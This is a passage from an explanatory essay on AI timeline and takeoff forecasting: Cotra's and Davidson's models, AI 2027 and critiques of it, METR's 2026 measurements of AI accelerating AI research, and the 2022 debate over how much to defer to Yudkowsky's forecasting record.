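Critics can also keep the structure of Davidson's model while disputing its inputs. One reviewer thought Davidson had overestimated how much research speeds up when more researchers work at the same time. Lowering that parameter from 0.7 to 0.1, with Davidson's other best guesses unchanged, delayed full automation by about five years, but the reviewer still used Davidson's model to get the new date.

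An early defence of Cotra's framework was that it assumes very little. Someone who thinks data is the bottleneck can raise the training requirement and assume it falls more slowly over time. The arithmetic works, but they have to convert that belief into the number of operations training would take with 2020 algorithms, which nobody has experience estimating. Most people will probably start from Cotra's number and adjust it.

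People who share a model can find the source of a disagreement much faster, though. Two people using Davidson's model can find the input responsible for their different dates in an afternoon, whereas Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks in 2008 partly on working out what they disagreed about.

### Kokotajlo and *AI 2027*

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, defended Cotra's framework and thought everyone should derive their timelines from variations on her model. He kept her method of calculation but recalls changing each input in her spreadsheet to what he thought was right, which gave him a median of about 2030, twenty years earlier than hers.

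In April 2025 Kokotajlo and four co-writers published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and superintelligence soon follows. One co-writer, Alexander, had explained both Cotra's and Davidson's reports to a wide readership. He had already co-written this forecast in the same tradition when he judged in 2026 that Cotra's framework had held up well.

People disagree about whether *AI 2027* builds on Cotra's work. In a LessWrong discussion, Kokotajlo agreed that he was standing on her shoulders, but another participant told him that his models were "obviously not building on Cotra's thing" and found it strange that he credited her. Yudkowsky asked why Kokotajlo didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method could produce either 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that he thought using the model had changed his intuitions, although it was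 hard to be sure. He added that he openly uses models to express and refine intuitions as well as to correct them.

*AI 2027* bases its date for the arrival of superhuman programmers mainly on measurements of what AI can do. It doesn't use Cotra's biological anchors, so it can't be used to test them. But its account of AI speeding up AI research is close to that of Davidson, who had built on Cotra's work. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, which also produced *AI 2027*, describes a single approach that passed from Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg to Cotra, and then to Davidson and Epoch AI's GATE model.

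The best-known detailed critique came from outside this group. In *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), the forum writer titotal examined how its forecasters had extended the time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI abilities. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people need for it, that an AI completes half the time. In one version of the forecast, each doubling of the horizon took 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, all the later ones, however many there are, finish within

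$$T\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.9^2 + \dots) = 10\,T$$

If T is four and a half months, the horizon becomes infinite in under four years, whether it starts at an hour or a second. Titotal objected that neither theory nor METR's past data justified this curve. There is some reason to expect a curve that reaches infinity, since an AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have no finite horizon. But that doesn't establish when it will happen, and the date in this model depended heavily on the assumed 10%. A user who only adjusts the inputs would not change the shape of the curve, which Titotal had criticized.

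### Crox's check

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with measurements that Epoch AI had since collected. Alexander reports in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* that effective compute had grown about 10.7 times a year, while Cotra and Davidson had expected about 3.6 times. Each year, physical computation had grown 3.6 times and algorithms had become three times as efficient. Without any help from AI, crossing a 10,000-fold gap would take about seven years at the forecast rate and a little under four at the measured rate.

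Epoch's figures account for only about half of the change in the interactive model's best guess from 2040 to 2030. Epoch's growth rates alone moved it to late 2034, although Alexander writes that the model gives 2030 once Crox enters Epoch's figures.

Crox also lowered the training requirement from 10³⁶ operations to 2 × 10³². He judged that the AI of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. He then calculated how much more compute full automation would need, using Davidson's model, in which going from 1% to full automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. With both changes, the model gave a date of late 2028. Crox settled on about 2030, the average across scenarios that included slower progress.

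The growth rates were measured, but the 2.5% was a judgement, as Crox acknowledged, and he converted it into a date using a gap that Davidson had guessed. The check shows that Davidson's growth rates were much too low and that correcting them moves the model's AGI date years earlier. It is much weaker evidence for the rest of the model, because Crox relied on the rest to arrive at 2030.

### METR's measurements in 2026

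METR updated its time horizons in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's original chart had shown the horizon doubling every four months, which is eightfold growth a year. In the update, METR added much longer tasks and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Davidson's model has no rule for converting time horizons into a share of the economy's tasks, so the update doesn't give a new date by itself, but it fits a much faster approach to full automation than he assumed.

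Progress was less even than the time horizons suggest. Newsroom America also reports that AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who found none of them useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If AI can do the easily checked fifth of the economy's work long before the rest, Davidson's gap is wide. Takeoff would then take longer, but AGI would arrive earlier for a given training requirement.

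METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was the most direct test of the feedback loop. Its main finding, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz adds that this is several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

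Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR disclosed the redactions and said that its own researchers and Anthropic's were still very unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen. Outsiders therefore have to take METR's word for much of the best evidence about the loop.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reconsidered each link in the loop. He thought better AI added much more research labour than he had previously believed. He changed his mind less about whether extra labour speeds up research when chips are scarce (the parameter *a* in the formula above). A doubling of speed ruled out the strongest claims that chips would hold research back, but a shortage of chips might still do so later. He also thought each unit of research now produced somewhat more progress, since part of the recent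 gain came from new training methods. Overall, he moved strongly towards expecting earlier automation of AI research, but only moderately towards expecting an intelligence explosion afterwards.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports his caution about the cause. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have produced that acceleration without much help from AI. Whatever the cause, entering a higher growth rate in Davidson's playground gives an earlier date, but that date still depends on Davidson's guess about how much harder it is to automate all cognitive work than to automate a fifth of it.

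## The 2022 dispute over Yudkowsky's track record

Readers who doubted Cotra's or Davidson's forecasts could change the inputs and see how the results changed. Yudkowsky gave few numbers, so people who relied on his opinion had to judge it by his past predictions. In April 2022 he wrote on LessWrong that humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. By the end of June, critics had reviewed his predictions going back to 1999.

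### "Death with Dignity"

The announcement appeared on 1 April under the title "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy". Jeffrey Ladish, an AI safety researcher, summarised it in *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*. Yudkowsky thought humanity was very likely doomed because AI alignment, the problem of getting an AI to pursue the goals its makers intend, was extremely hard and nobody had a plan that could plausibly work. He wanted people to raise the log odds of survival, a measure on which going from a 0.01% chance to 0.1% counts about as much as going from 0.1% to 1%. He thought they should do this by aiming to die with dignity. Ladish objected to that aim because he found the phrase depressing and didn't expect it to help him.

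The title was an April Fools' joke, but the forecast was serious. Yudkowsky had said much the same thing, using the same phrase, in a discussion published the previous November. One reader said the April post had brought them to tears.

Garfinkel later argued that this reaction was evidence of deference. Yudkowsky's substantial arguments came in a later post, and Garfinkel couldn't imagine a similar announcement by anyone else having nearly as much effect. He is probably right, since someone who already knew the arguments had little reason to become more pessimistic on hearing how confident Yudkowsky was, unless they gave his confidence some weight. But some readers may have already half believed what he said and been upset by its bluntness without changing their minds. Nobody seems to have recorded what readers thought before and after the announcement.

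A small poll of that kind, in November 2021, was about takeoff itself. Thirty-five readers of a written debate between Yudkowsky and Christiano rated their views before and after reading it, on a scale from 1 (agreeing with Christiano) to 9 (agreeing with Yudkowsky). The average rose from 5.2 to 6.06 and the median from 5 to 7. Yudkowsky had supplied most of the arguments, while Christiano had mainly looked for something to bet on, so the shift could easily be due to persuasion rather than deference.

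One participant in the discussion of the poll described how a careful reader might have responded to the new arguments. They would have moved the reader's independent impression towards Yudkowsky's view, but the reader's all-things-considered view away from it, because the reader had expected his arguments to be better. People who defer to a thinker partly trust that he has good reasons he hasn't yet given. If he gives them and they are weaker than expected, those people should defer to him less.

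### What counts as a forecasting record

On 20 May 2022 the forum writer Jotto999 criticised Yudkowsky for implying that he was an unusually good forecaster. In *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, Jotto999 compared him to a financial pundit who keeps warning of trouble, says nobody can predict recessions, and takes credit whenever the market falls. Jotto999 argued that to earn a forecaster's prestige, people must register their predictions in advance, word them clearly enough that everyone can agree on what happened, give probabilities, and make enough predictions to rule out luck and selective memory.

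Yudkowsky had mocked Metaculus forecasters for slowly moving towards conclusions he had reached years earlier, but he hadn't published forecasts that anyone could compare with theirs. He also claimed that events since his 2008 debate with Hanson had fit his views better than Hanson's, which Jotto999 dismissed as an opinion formed in hindsight. Yudkowsky had even advised Christiano to build a reputation by saying what he found predictable about the next five years.

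Yudkowsky had said he avoided naming years because he feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than the intuitions behind them, and that discussing timelines was bad for people's mental health. Jotto999 replied that forecasters get better at stating probabilities with practice, and that repeatedly telling people they are doomed doesn't protect their mental health either. Jotto999 also rejected the argument that short-term questions can't test long-term judgement. Doing badly on three-year questions is a reason to doubt someone's thirty-year forecasts, even though someone who does well on them may still fail over thirty years.

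A colleague of Yudkowsky's answered that hardly anyone in the field met this standard, and that applying it to him alone was unfair. The colleague guessed that a hundred predictions about AI benchmarks would supply only 1% to 10% of the evidence about how well someone reasons about AGI. A later reviewer on LessWrong accepted the main point but thought Jotto999 had focused far too much on Yudkowsky.

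The colleague also noticed that some critics said both that Yudkowsky had no forecasting record and that his record was poor, and that they supported the second claim with predictions that would have failed Jotto999's tests. The colleague's complaint is fair, because remarks from 2008 that are too vague to count as successes are also too vague to count as clear failures. By the strict standard, Yudkowsky had almost no record, good or bad, and the same was true of most people the community trusted on takeoff. He had invited the criticism by claiming to be better than others.

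Yudkowsky did make a few bets. In one, recorded in LessWrong's registry of bets, he wrongly predicted that physicists would turn out to be mistaken about the Higgs boson. He also had an AI-related bet with the economist Bryan Caplan, for which Jotto999 praised him, and one with Christiano about a mathematics contest.

### Garfinkel's complaint

On 19 June 2022, Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. He argued that people should not defer to Yudkowsky about AI risk more than to anyone else who was smart and had thought about it for a long time. Garfinkel was also worried about AI, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-middle single digits, which he called extremely high.

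He gave six examples of what he saw as overconfidence and said they were cherry-picked. He expected a full review to reflect better on Yudkowsky, and thought there was about a 50% chance that he would later want to correct something. He defended choosing bad predictions by saying that Yudkowsky was already highly respected and often drew attention to his good ones. He also acknowledged that Yudkowsky had never asked for deference and had often warned against it.

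### Nanotechnology and an early AGI

Yudkowsky's oldest predictions failed. In 1999 he guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and thought it virtually certain that somebody would deliberately misuse it. He hoped superintelligence would come first. As Garfinkel understood it, Yudkowsky's beliefs about nanotechnology were a large part of the reason for founding the institute that became MIRI, which at first set out to build AGI.

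In 2001 the institute expected its AI to surpass people between 2005 and 2020, most likely around 2008 or 2010. It also sponsored a new programming language called Flare, whose developers expected it to solve problems that no other language realistically could. Garfinkel, who admitted he hadn't properly read Yudkowsky's early AI designs, knew of no promising later research that built on them.

Yudkowsky's defenders mostly pointed to his age. He was about twenty in 1999, and one defender thought he had written the first version of the nanotechnology passage at about seventeen. That defender compared Garfinkel's method to digging up someone's school essays, and admitted having believed as a teenager that any nuclear power plant was quite likely to explode in a given year. On his website, Yudkowsky tells readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of another person with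 the same name. The institute had also described its 2001 forecast as only a guess, heavily dependent on funding.

Garfinkel replied that few people of that age conclude that a new technology will soon kill everyone, found an organisation to prevent it, and spend years working on the problem. He was also struck by how closely the 1999 prediction resembled the one Yudkowsky was making about AI in 2022.

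The resemblance makes the nanotechnology forecast worth knowing about. But the forecast is a single case from 23 years earlier, and it is better evidence of Yudkowsky's taste for dramatic conclusions than of how well he later understood AI. The AGI forecast was less confident than it looks when people quote only the years 2008 and 2010. Its boldest claim was that a tiny institute could build AGI at all.

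### Scoring the 2008 debate

Garfinkel's most important example for takeoff was Yudkowsky's side of the 2008 debate with Hanson. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident, and that the growing importance of computing power and data had since favoured Hanson's view. He also noted that Hanson had praised Cyc, a project to build AI by manually entering facts about the world into a database, which now looks like a dead end.

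*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* (2023) compares, for each claim in the debate, how surprised Yudkowsky's and Hanson's followers would have been by the next fifteen years. The table gives the results.

| Question | Yudkowsky's view | Hanson's view | Closer to events by 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Cyc a promising route to AI? | No | Yes | Yudkowsky |
| Which will come first, AI or computer copies of brains? | AI | Copies, by a small margin | Yudkowsky, slightly |
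| Will AIs easily share what they have learned? | No | Yes, as designs become standard | Hanson |
| Will one project's improvements help other projects? | Not much | Yes | Hanson |
| Do algorithms matter much more than computing power? | Yes | No | Hanson |
| Can a good design do without the knowledge people have built up? | Largely | No | Unclear |
| Will a few big insights be enough? | Yes, perhaps ten | No, it takes many small ones | Hanson, on one reading |

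The writer concluded that Hanson had done a little better than Yudkowsky, but that someone who cared a lot about Cyc might call it a draw. Hanson had reasoned from the history of other technologies, and Yudkowsky from skulls, chimpanzees and evolution. Yudkowsky's claims about computing power mostly turned out to be wrong.

Several of these verdicts are open to dispute. Commenters objected that companies usually train a new language model from scratch instead of transferring what an old one has learned. Developers can merge two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but the networks generally need to share a starting point and their early training. But developers often train one model on another's answers, and Hanson could reasonably count that as sharing. One commenter gave the point about sharing to Yudkowsky but would have given Hanson the one about human knowledge, because the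 language models of 2023 relied heavily on imitating people.

That question has since become harder to judge. AlphaGo Zero needed no human games, while GPT-4 learned from a very large amount of human writing. Newer reasoning models combine the two approaches by learning first from human text and then practising on problems whose answers a computer can check.

Yudkowsky also claimed credit for an argument that is hard to find in the debate. He later recalled telling Hanson that people have no special part of the brain for designing cars, and said that GPT-3 had turned out even more general, and simpler in design, than he had argued. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports that searching the text for "car", "automobile" and "cortex" did not turn up that argument. Yudkowsky did say in the debate that an AI able to do biology research at a human level would also be able to learn many other jobs,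 but that doesn't imply that its design would be simple. He may have made the argument somewhere else, but registering predictions in advance prevents this kind of confusion.

One of Yudkowsky's defenders cited Christiano as saying that Hanson's predictions looked particularly bad. Christiano replied that he had said this only about timelines, where Hanson expected AI much later. He thought events had been closer to Hanson's view on whether progress would be continuous and whether one project would pull far ahead. Christiano was not neutral, since he described his own views on takeoff speed as generally similar to Hanson's, but he still criticized Hanson's timelines. His mixed assessment is close to the result of the 2023 scoring.

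### Arguments that looked too strong

Garfinkel's remaining complaints about Yudkowsky's forecasts concerned arguments for AI risk, which no event has yet settled. He thought that by the early 2010s Yudkowsky was writing as though the case for doom were nearly decisive, even though it still had important gaps and often relied on the assumption of a fast takeoff.

A defender replied that whether takeoff lasted a week or a year made little difference to the danger. Garfinkel answered that one premise on a list Yudkowsky gave Caplan was that AI might gain abilities very rapidly. He added that Bostrom spent two chapters on fast takeoff and the power it might give one project before discussing what goals such an AI would have, and that several of the best-known early papers had "intelligence explosion" in their titles.

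Garfinkel was right that fast takeoff was central to the early case, but that is weak evidence that Yudkowsky was overconfident. Yudkowsky recalled putting the chance of doom at around 50% then, and someone who thought the argument was nearly airtight would normally give a higher number. His published writing may have sounded more certain than he was, in which case readers who deferred to its tone would have ended up more confident than he was.

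The other disputed argument concerned coherence. Inconsistent preferences can cost an agent money. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, it will pay a little for each swap and finish with what it had at the start. A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that an agent whose preferences meet certain consistency conditions acts as though it were maximising the expected value of some quantity, called utility. In 2016 Yudkowsky opened an introduction to AI risk with an argument of this kind.

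The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that this is very little help in predicting what an AI will do, because almost any behaviour, even twitching forever, maximises some utility function. Garfinkel found the objection convincing. But a defender said that Yudkowsky had never relied on the theorem alone, and that the stronger version of his argument was that competition puts agents that waste resources at a disadvantage. This example has little to do with takeoff speed, and Garfinkel later said he might drop it.

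### Whether Yudkowsky admitted his mistakes

Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky had never publicly taken his failed forecasts into account. Yudkowsky had written about his early errors, but mainly to explain why he had been slow to see that an AI might be dangerous. Garfinkel could not find any place where Yudkowsky asked what the nanotechnology forecast implied about his later warnings.

A defender pointed to a passage in Yudkowsky's 2021 essay on biological anchors about a "certain teenaged futurist", Yudkowsky himself, who wrote in 1999 that the most realistic date for a self-improving AI was 2020 and that a nanotechnology war would come before 2015. He presents the prediction as simply wrong, and explains that he had not yet learned to put probability distributions on his forecasts. He also says he dislikes people who make a mistake and then assume nobody else could have done better.

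Yudkowsky also acknowledged in the 2021 discussions that neural networks had improved faster and become general sooner than he had argued to Hanson. He had thought an AI would need to improve itself to reach interesting levels, but it turned out that abilities could grow a great deal without self-improvement.

Garfinkel overstated Yudkowsky's silence about his errors. Yudkowsky had admitted them, but in passing, in long dialogues that few newcomers would read. Garfinkel had a stronger case that Yudkowsky had drawn no visible lesson about being so confident of disaster. But as a defender pointed out, it is not fair to expect Yudkowsky to admit errors in arguments he still believes.

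### What Garfinkel took back

After the discussion, Garfinkel posted a long list of things he would change. The most important concerned his main claim, that Yudkowsky's estimates deserved no more weight than those of other established researchers. He still believed this but admitted that he had hardly argued for it. He had listed the bad predictions without weighing them against Yudkowsky's long experience and original ideas. He thought he should have either defended the claim or presented the post as "some evidence" about Yudkowsky's reliability.

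He also explained how he had chosen his examples. A few years earlier, he had read old papers and mailing lists and got the impression that a dramatic and overconfident belief had guided Yudkowsky's work at every stage of his career. For his examples, he picked the first such beliefs that came to mind. When he realised he couldn't show that they were representative, he labelled them cherry-picked.

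This makes the list somewhat better evidence than the label suggests. Almost anyone who writes for twenty years will say some foolish things, and a critic can make them look bad by picking those out. Garfinkel tried to choose the beliefs on which Yudkowsky had based his work, which are a fairer test than stray remarks. But he chose them after forming his opinion, and nobody had compiled a similar list for anyone else. One defender was sure he could write a more damaging post about any central figure in effective altruism, and another commenter replied that this would be a good idea if he did it politely.

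Garfinkel narrowed his claim about takeoff, saying only that it would have been unreasonable in the early or mid-2000s to be very confident of a fast takeoff, because the arguments had significant gaps. He denied having meant that the field had since reached a consensus against a fast takeoff. The narrower claim is much easier to defend because it doesn't depend on how takeoff turns out.

He did not withdraw his views that Yudkowsky was biased towards dramatic predictions and that deference to Yudkowsky had a large effect on the community. He also still supported discussing influential people's records in public.

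Ngo thought some people gave Yudkowsky's views too much weight, but he objected strongly to the post. He argued that Yudkowsky had been one of the best thinkers on a very difficult subject, and that anyone who does pioneering work will have a mixed record. Yudkowsky had taken advanced AI seriously when few others did, which counts as a success even though he gave no probability. Ngo also cited the effective altruism community's strong movement towards Yudkowsky's views over the previous decade, but this is weaker evidence, because members who simply deferred to him would have moved the same way.

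### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky's clearest success came from a bet. In their November 2021 debate, he and Christiano struggled to find a disagreement that would be settled soon, and eventually chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano first put the chance of an AI winning gold in 2024 at about 1%. Yudkowsky gave at least a 16% chance of it happening by the end of 2025. After looking up old problems and the scores needed for medals, Christiano raised his estimate to 8% for a gold by 2025. Forecasters on Metaculus also gave about 8%. Christiano recorded the terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, and later treated Yudkowsky's prediction as exactly 16%.

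In July 2025 Google and OpenAI both announced that their systems had solved five of the six problems, just enough for a gold medal. Christiano confirmed the result.

Christiano had said in advance that a win would earn Yudkowsky one bit of credit. A bit of evidence doubles the odds. Yudkowsky had given the event twice the probability that Christiano had, while Christiano had given its failure only slightly more probability than Yudkowsky had:

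$$\log_2\frac{0.16}{0.08} = 1 \qquad\qquad \log_2\frac{0.92}{0.84} \approx 0.13$$

Someone who had thought the two men equally likely to be the better forecaster should therefore now give Yudkowsky a 67% chance of being the better one. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit of evidence in his favour, since both men expected that outcome.

Even a one-bit update, which would double Yudkowsky's relative weight, is generous, because both men had thought about the question only briefly and neither number was the product of a whole theory of AI. A commenter suggested increasing his relative weight by about 5% instead, which would move an even split to 51%. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

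Bets like this are a slow way to find out whom to trust. Suppose the two men made many similar, independent bets and Yudkowsky's 16% was exactly right each time. He would gain one bit of evidence in 16% of them and lose 0.13 bits in the other 84%, an average gain of 0.05 bits per bet. Odds of 99 to 1 in his favour would take about 6.6 bits, or roughly 130 bets. Nobody proposes deferring about takeoff to another commenter who had put the chance of gold at 30%, calling it just an intuition, though by the same arithmetic that commenter scored nearly a bit more than Yudkowsky.

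The bet was also only loosely connected to takeoff. Before the result, Christiano guessed that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, and his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. But he warned that the bet mostly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. Theorem proving had attracted little investment and had no trend to extrapolate, so a surprise there wouldn't refute his belief that progress is smooth in crowded, valuable fields.

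The way AI won gold is also stronger evidence for AI arriving early than for AI arriving suddenly. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) pointed out that the contest had only one hard problem that year, and that neither system solved it. The other five were no harder than problems AI could already solve. In 2024 a specialised Google system had solved four problems, one of them harder than any of those five. The writer was impressed, however, that the 2025 systems produced five proofs without a logical gap, although they could submit only one attempt at each.

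Weaker systems had therefore come first, and large companies had built them. Christiano had underestimated the speed of progress, but it followed much the pattern he expected. He had also given a 4% chance to an AI solving the hardest problem, which was the one problem that both systems failed to solve in 2025. Yudkowsky never gave a probability for that, so neither man earned credit for it.

### What the need for computing power tells us

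The leading AI systems need enormous amounts of computing power, which counts heavily against Yudkowsky's 2008 picture of a small team with a few insights and little hardware. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* dates the shift toward heavy computing to AlexNet, whose builders ran it on graphics chips to make it much larger. From 2012 to 2020, the computing power used for training doubled about every six months. Even a frugal startup in 2023 needed a machine that would have been the most powerful supercomputer in the world in 2008.

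It also counts against the idea that AI would hardly affect the world until it began improving itself. Companies can spend billions on computing power partly because investors and customers already value weaker systems. By 2022 Christiano thought a takeover by nine people in a basement was, if anything, less likely than it had seemed in 2008. The question had become whether a company already worth trillions of dollars could suddenly grow many times larger.

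AI's reliance on computing power doesn't refute Yudkowsky's guess that a desktop computer from 2008 could run a human-level mind. His guess was about the best possible program, and nobody knows how good that program is. Epoch AI has measured algorithms becoming three times as efficient every year. If that continues, the computing power needed for a given ability will fall about 59,000-fold in a decade. But researchers found those improvements by running experiments on a great deal of hardware. In 2021 Yudkowsky attributed the reliance on computing power to the researchers' limits rather than to any basic fact about computer science. That may save his theory, but his forecast of what real researchers would do was wrong.

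Yudkowsky's central claim, that one AI would outgrow the rest of the world within weeks or hours, remains untested. AI now speeds up AI research, as METR found in October 2026, but people still direct the work. Dependence on hardware could slow further progress if each improvement needs a bigger data centre, or speed it up if an AI finds a much better algorithm that can run on existing data centres.

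Nobody has found a good way to bet on this either. In 2021 Yudkowsky expected the world economy to keep growing at about 5% a year until AI suddenly killed everyone. Christiano put only a 25% chance on four consecutive years of growth above 10% before 2045, so even he didn't expect to win a bet on that. The problem was worse for Yudkowsky because, as Christiano noted when they discussed terms, it was hard for him to win before 2045 unless the world ended, and they would have to agree to settle the bet just before that happened.

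## From a track record to a weight

The two sides in the 2022 dispute disagreed about how much weight to give someone with Yudkowsky's record, though neither denied that the record was mixed. Garfinkel wanted readers to treat Yudkowsky like any other experienced researcher, while Ngo thought that most effective altruists who deferred carefully would give Yudkowsky's views more weight than they already did.

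### Original ideas and reliable probabilities

In the discussion under *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was an unusually innovative thinker but denied that this made his probabilities more reliable than other researchers'. He argued that the community already took AI risk seriously by 2022 and so mainly needed to know whether the chance of everyone dying soon was nearer 5% or 99%.

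Garfinkel would give pioneers some extra weight, if only because they have usually thought about their subject the longest. But he also saw reasons to expect them to be overconfident. They may be attached to their theories, and they may have been early only because they became sure before the evidence justified it. People who resisted an idea and later accepted it have at least shown that they can change their minds. Karnofsky, for example, publicly dismissed much of the worry about AI, later came to share it, and then wrote about what he had got wrong.

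Suppose a thousand people are each 90% sure that a different strange idea is important, and fifty of them turn out to be right. Those fifty become famous pioneers, although the thousand as a group were wildly overconfident. If some of the thousand could tell good ideas from bad ones, those people will be overrepresented among the fifty. The pioneers' success is therefore some evidence of good judgement, but it doesn't show that they will be right about 90% of the future claims they are 90% sure of.

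Garfinkel also thought that Yudkowsky's influence was no reason to defer to him. He argued that if Yudkowsky had never published anything and a freak magnetic storm had put the same ideas into his readers' heads, Yudkowsky's beliefs would be just as reliable as they are now. A commenter replied that by publishing, Yudkowsky had also correctly judged which ideas were important.

Ngo replied that people greatly underestimate how rare original ideas are, because the arguments for AI risk look easy to invent in hindsight. He added that most people without a mixed record have never made a big claim. He accepted that Yudkowsky tended to be overconfident, but thought readers should correct for this and still give heavy weight to the general direction of his views.

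He also thought Garfinkel's way of judging people would reward the wrong ones. Someone who says little makes few visible mistakes. Someone who reports only an all-things-considered view will sound more moderate than someone who reports an independent impression, even if the second person understands the subject better. If people then defer to whoever sounds moderate, they end up in the circular deference that Ngo feared, "deferring to people who are deferring to people who…", and the few with new ideas lose their influence.

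Ngo identified a real bias. Yudkowsky seldom says whether the views he reports take his colleagues' opinions into account, so it is hard to tell whether he is worse calibrated than they are or just less inclined to average his opinions with theirs. Either way, a reader who wants a probability to act on has to discount his numbers.

One commenter took a position between Garfinkel's and Ngo's. The commenter thought Yudkowsky had been the best person in the world to defer to about AGI from about 2004 to 2014, though on reflection Bostrom might have been slightly better. The commenter also thought Yudkowsky had probably stayed in the top ten since, and advised readers to move towards his probabilities without adopting them. For example, readers might conclude that humanity was probably doomed, but not that the chance was 99%.

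People also disagreed about whether being confidently right should earn extra credit. Yudkowsky had long insisted that the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality, was plainly correct. A physicist who agreed thought Yudkowsky deserved more credit for saying so without hedging. A critic replied that Yudkowsky could be right and still overconfident, for instance if he gave a probability of 99.99999% when the evidence supported only 99.9%.

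The measure used for the Olympiad bet shows how little the extra confidence can earn. If many-worlds is right, going from 99.9% to 99.99999% gains

$$\log_2\frac{0.9999999}{0.999} \approx 0.0014 \text{ bits}$$

If the answer is wrong, the same step loses about 13.3 bits. So one correct answer given with extreme confidence is almost no evidence that the extra confidence was justified.

### How much the weight matters

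Ngo argued that overconfidence often makes little difference to decisions. Suppose Yudkowsky gives 90% to a claim that deserves 45%, which a forecaster would consider a serious error. Ngo thought a funder who overestimates a project's value by a factor of two will usually still make the same grant, because everything else about grants in AI safety is so uncertain.

Rohin Shah replied that the differences could be thousands of times larger. His first example was work to prevent a pandemic that would wipe out humanity. That work only matters if AI doesn't kill everyone, so its value is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is the chance of doom from AI. Shah understood Yudkowsky to put *p* at about 99.99%, which reduces the work's value by a factor of 10,000. Shah's own estimate was under 50%, which reduces it by a factor of less than two.

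Shah had heard the 99.99% figure second-hand. Another participant guessed that Yudkowsky's real estimate was about 95%, and that the higher figure left out the possibility that his claims were too pessimistic. At 95%, preventing pandemics keeps a twentieth of its value instead of a ten-thousandth, making it worth 500 times as much. This difference may not matter to someone deciding whether to work on AI safety, but it should matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to leave pandemic prevention for it. Even in Ngo's example, if the claim is that AI will kill everyone, lowering *p* from 90% to 45% raises 1 − *p* from 10% to 55%.

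Shah also asked whether there should be an organisation to solve Yudkowsky's health problems. Shah guessed that Yudkowsky thought he could cut the risk of extinction by about ten percentage points if he had more energy and better project management. He guessed that Yudkowsky also thought the rest of the field could cut it by no more than 0.01 points, even with full funding. On those numbers, helping Yudkowsky would be 1,000 times as important as all other alignment work. Shah thought it was ten to a hundred times less important than the other work, so he and Yudkowsky would differ by a factor of at least 10,000.

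Ngo thought these numbers were probably uncharitable, and he calculated the organisation's value differently. He assumed that it depended mainly on whether a few claims behind Yudkowsky's research were right. Suppose Yudkowsky gives them a 90% chance, while Ngo and every other researcher give them 10%. Ngo halved Yudkowsky's 90% to correct for overconfidence, gave the result 30% of the weight, and gave everyone else the remaining 70%:

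$$0.3 \times (0.9 \times 0.5) + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.205$$

Ignoring Yudkowsky would give 0.1, so deferring to him this much only about doubles the project's value.

The two men got such different answers mainly because Ngo assumed that people disagreed only about whether the claims were true, and agreed on what the organisation would achieve if they were. With probabilities between 10% and 90%, their estimates of its value could then differ by at most a factor of nine. Shah let people disagree about how much each project would achieve, which has no such limit. He also compared the organisation with the rest of the field, while Ngo valued it alone. Shah objected that, by Ngo's method, no project could be much more than ten times as valuable as any other that a critic thought was good.

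The weights given to Shah's and Yudkowsky's estimates can change which project looks better. Suppose Shah thinks the rest of the field could cut the risk by one percentage point, and a healthier Yudkowsky could cut it by 0.1 points. If Yudkowsky's estimates get 30% of the weight and Shah's get 70%, helping Yudkowsky is worth about 3.1 points and helping the rest of the field is worth 0.7. If Yudkowsky's estimates get only 5%, helping him is worth about 0.6 points and helping the rest of the field is worth 0.95. Helping Yudkowsky becomes the better project once his estimates get more than about 8% of the weight.

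This is a good reason to care about the weight, but also to distrust the averaging. Yudkowsky's view determines the result with only 8% of the weight because it includes such a large estimate of his own impact, and anyone who claimed a large enough effect could do the same with 1%.

### Combining advice instead of probabilities

Ngo concluded that he and Shah had been combining the wrong things, and a few weeks later he set out an alternative in *Making decisions using multiple worldviews* (Ngo, 2022). He used "worldview" to mean any outlook that can be consulted separately from others, such as an ideology, a scientific theory or one person's perspective. He argued that when people can't merge several worldviews into a coherent one, they should work out what they should do according to each one and then combine the advice.

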